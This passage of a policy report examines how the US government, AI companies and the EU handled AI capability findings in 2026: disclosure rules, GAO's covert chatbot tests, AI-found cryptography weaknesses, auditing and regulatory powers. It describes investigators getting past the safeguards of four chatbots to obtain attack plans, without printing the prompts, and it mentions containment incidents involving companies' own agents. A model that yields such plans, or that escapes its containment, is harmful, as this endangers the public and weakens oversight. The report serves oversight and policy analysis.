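| Test questions and methods of elicitation | Keep secret while the test is in use | Developers could train on the questions, and attackers could copy the methods |
| Working attacks and unrepaired flaws | Keep secret, but tell whoever can make the repair | Attackers could use them immediately |
| The exact threshold | Keep secret, but let cleared outsiders check it | Developers could aim just below it |
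| The fact that a test took place, with the model's version and the date | Publish when the developer releases the model | It gives attackers almost nothing |
| The broad result | Publish as a range or category, with the size of the test | Defenders can prepare without seeing the method |
| What the developer and the government did about it | Publish once any repair is in place | Legislators can check that somebody acted |

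Whether to keep the threshold secret is the hardest decision. A developer cannot easily tell whether to ask for a review if it does not know what the government is looking for. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to expecting companies to recognise a model above the threshold when they were making one. The government could publish a lower, approximate level at which a company should ask for a review, and keep the exact threshold secret.

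The government will sometimes need to delay publishing the broad result. If it reports that a widely available model can break into a certain kind of industrial equipment, attackers may act before the owners do. The owners should hear first, through the clearinghouse or their regulator. The delay also needs an end date. The general rules on classification already require officials to set a date for declassification, but the best models change every few months, so the score would stop being useful before the usual limit of ten years.

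Even when there is no flaw to repair, the government could disclose whether the developer delayed the release, limited it to certain users or strengthened a safeguard, and whether a second test followed. None of this would reveal how the model hacks. The order's published terms do not require anyone to collect this information, even in secret.

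## Autumn 2026: what governments did with AI findings

The NSA's tests of new models remained secret, but two other sets of AI findings became at least partly public. On 18 November 2026, GAO released the results of covert tests on four popular chatbots. In the week beginning 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government disclosed that work with unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private.

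### GAO's covert tests of chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI products to threaten national security and the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most widely used products, in spring 2026. They used two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two products to each. The developers did not know about the tests.

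Every product at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained an attack plan from each product in less than 12 hours. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO named the four products but withheld the prompts, the technical instructions and which product produced which plan.

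The safeguards look much better when measured by individual prompts instead of completed plans. According to Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, one company discussed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and said that a third had drawn harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026).

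Those three thirds account for every answer and include no harmful ones, yet GAO got its plan. Perhaps too few prompts succeeded to show up in such round figures, in which case the company needs to make its refusals more reliable. Or the investigators may have built the plan partly from answers that looked harmless individually. To catch that, the company would need to watch for a dangerous pattern across a whole conversation.

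Even a very reliable safeguard may not stop a persistent user. If it fails independently on 1 per cent of prompts, the chance of at least one failure in 300 prompts is about 95 per cent. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their chances may be higher.

GAO ran the experiment only once with each product. If all four had the same chance of producing a plan, four successes in four attempts would put the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on that chance at about 47 per cent. But the products and scenarios differed, and a single success puts the lower bound for any one product at 5 per cent. The results also can't be used to rank the products. FedScoop reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models.

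GAO found that the information in the plans was not new, but that the products had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, GAO would have needed a comparison group of similar people working without a chatbot, as in an uplift study. The tests are strong evidence that the safeguards could fail but weaker evidence of how much an attacker would gain. GAO cautioned that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

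All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Anthropic said it assumes that any single protection can fail, so it uses several layers. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request so they could look for the failures. But seven months passed between the April tests and the public release. Without a retest, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the improvements would have stopped the investigators.

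Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), which covers GAO's summary in detail, mentions no recommendations. GAO normally reviews government programmes and cannot order a private company to repair a product. It could still have asked Congress to assign an agency to repeat the tests, which would have made someone responsible for the problem.

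The next step may be a Senate hearing. Hassan, who takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, plans to devote one of her first hearings to AI risks (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO has accepted a separate request from Representative Pfluger to review how agencies work with technology companies to counter extremists' use of AI. GAO was still waiting for staff to finish other work when MeriTalk asked about that review.

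The GAO tests produced a finding and a written account, and the companies have the authority and money to make repairs. There is no public list of corrective actions, no deadline and no retest. If the companies' account is right, the tests fit best under "partly acted on", although the companies may have made some of the improvements without the tests.

A retest would be fairly simple. GAO could repeat the scenarios on the current products, using some new prompts in case a company had trained its model to refuse the old ones.

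### The published lattice results

An earlier cryptographic finding from Anthropic led to quick action. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a NIST standard. HAWK's designers then withdrew it, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), a blog post for the security company Entrust. This counts as "acted on directly", but it was an easy case because the attack affected no system in use.

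On 30 November, Anthropic published further results, this time on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and lattice cryptography relies on grid problems that are very hard to solve in hundreds of dimensions. It is a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient.

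Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. They published their review on the same day as the papers, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

The main result is a quantum attack whose cost grows unusually slowly as the lattice problem gets larger. Cryptographers call this growth "quasi-polynomial". If n measures the size of the problem, a simple example is n^(log₂ n), compared with 2^n for exponential growth:

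| Size of the problem, n | Exponential cost, 2^n | Quasi-polynomial cost, n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |

The actual attack requires far more computation than this example. The number of operations also depends on k, the number of structured components in the lattice, and grows roughly as n raised to the power of log n times a polynomial in k. The attack gains its advantage as n grows, but NIST's two standards keep n at 256 and increase k to provide more security. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms.

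The reviewers therefore advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. They thought somebody would probably improve the attack soon, so they also recommended the highest security level each application could support, and designs that let engineers quickly replace a cryptographic method. On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

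The review took two weeks and gave the public an independent judgement as soon as the results came out. Limited disclosure worked well here because the reviewers had the technical details and could publish their conclusions. Other experts could soon check both the papers and the review, whereas nobody outside government could check the red team's proof in Eligible Receiver 97.

The reviewers had to take some claims on trust. Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, but a failed search means little unless readers know how hard the company looked. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Government testers could publish the same information about their attempts to elicit a model's capabilities.

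The steps from finding to official assessment are in place for the lattice results. No emergency repair was necessary, but NIST has not yet acted on the reviewers' request to prioritise standards with a wider variety of designs.

### The unpublished weaknesses

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. These disclosures were separate from the lattice papers, though the timing made the two easy to confuse.

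| | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Affected cryptography | Structured lattices, including those behind two new NIST standards | Some cryptography in current use, which officials have not named |
| Independent public review | CIRG, on the day of publication | None |
| Official advice | Continue moving to post-quantum standards | Move to them faster |

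The NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move. Its guidance told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, endorsed the government's call, according to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

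NIST's statement the next day did little to clear up the confusion. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, pointed out that NIST's expression of confidence seemed to concern only the published lattice research. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he wrote that the agency had named no affected algorithms and had not said whether the private findings required a quantum computer. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring older methods.

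Outsiders tried to work out the missing details. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, studied the methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that an ordinary computer might be able to attack a common type called 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier, the security expert who had followed California's voting machine review, wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves was "broken". But cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it works better than it should, even if nobody could carry out the attack in practice.

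Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into government warnings about encryption. Other experts agreed that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the unpublished weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) called the whole disclosure "messy and confusing".

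There is a good case for withholding the method. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a quick patch cannot remove them, and replacing encryption across the internet will take years. Even naming the affected algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But Valsorda's analysis suggests that the NSA's own guidance may already have given them a hint, while leaving hospitals and banks unsure how worried to be.

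A small outside panel could have helped, as one did with the lattice results. Its members would have had to keep the method secret but could have published a judgement on how urgent the problem was and whether the official advice was adequate. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew about the findings had promised to keep quiet. He warned that panic could push organisations into a rushed upgrade that might bring down important systems.

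This arrangement would be less reliable than the lattice review, because readers could not check the panel's reasoning. The panel would also need to be independent of the NSA. Soghoian asked whether the agency had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use, though he had no evidence of this. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it finds, but he thought the process probably did not cover attacks on the mathematics itself.

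Officials could recommend a remedy without revealing the weakness because NIST had already approved the replacement standards. Agencies were also already under a June executive order to speed up the transition. The utilities in the Aurora case had received a general warning too, but many were unsure what to do about it.

These findings belong under "partly acted on". Before any known attack, the NSA issued new guidance, and Anthropic and OpenAI changed their schedules. But many organisations still have to replace their encryption, and NIST has not yet published the new timetable.

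### The reported request for a pause

Officials had also reportedly tried to limit the research itself. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, described a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography work and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request from the administration, but could not establish whether every company had complied.

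The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may be partly compatible if officials asked for limits on one line of research and didn't see that as slowing AI in general. Nobody has published the request, so outsiders can't tell whether it was advice or something closer to an order.

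VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. That is a reason to produce fewer dangerous results, especially since AI companies had recently struggled to contain their own agents. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that foreign laboratories would make similar discoveries anyway, and that finding weaknesses early gave defenders time to respond. If the companies could secure their work well enough, they could reduce the risk of theft without giving up that time.

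VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models or the legal power that officials used. Executive Order 14409 describes a voluntary system, so if the claim is right, the government has been using more authority than the order gives it.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

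On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration set deadlines for it on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

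This arrangement has a named company and a date, which the GAO findings lacked. But the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first audit contracts may not match the rules the auditors later have to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors. Banks do the same under CBEST, but their regulator can check for interference.

The announced deadlines do not specify who will see the auditors' findings or what will happen if a company does not fix a serious problem they find. These gaps matter more because the Accord is voluntary. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing whether a model's safeguards work, so the standards would also need to require technical tests and retests.

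### The European Commission's powers

European officials can compel companies to act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

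The Commission's first major use of these powers may concern the containment incidents of 2026. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they tested and contained their models, according to another article in The Next Web. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so the Commission has a finding, and it knows who is responsible. It still has to open the investigations and establish that the law applies. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers tests of this kind. If they are right, the Commission may have strong powers over a model on sale in Europe but little power over a dangerous test before the model's release.

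Companies may also disclose less if candour leads to an investigation. The Commission could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure and completed repairs as reasons for a lower fine. It should still be able to penalise the underlying failure, because otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by reporting an incident it had done little to prevent.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of "regulatory capture"

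In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an American law that would go further. The law proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

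If officials could block training, they could act on a capability test before a company finished the model. The 30-day review under the executive order comes later, shortly before the model reaches trusted partners. By then the company has already paid to train the model, and there may already be something to steal. A permanent evaluator could also follow up on a finding and check whether the fix worked.

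David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic could pay for assessments and survive a long delay more easily than a new competitor could, so Amodei's support for the law is weak evidence that it would serve the public.

But the proposal targets the leading companies, so it would initially spare most small ones. It would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training. Sacks's objection would be stronger if the companies could write the technical standards themselves, as the electricity industry did at the time of Aurora.

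None of the proposed powers exists until Congress passes a law. Legislators would have to decide which test results justified stopping a training run, who could review the evidence, and how a company could appeal. They would also have to fund enough government specialists to judge the results, or the evaluators would depend on the companies to interpret them.
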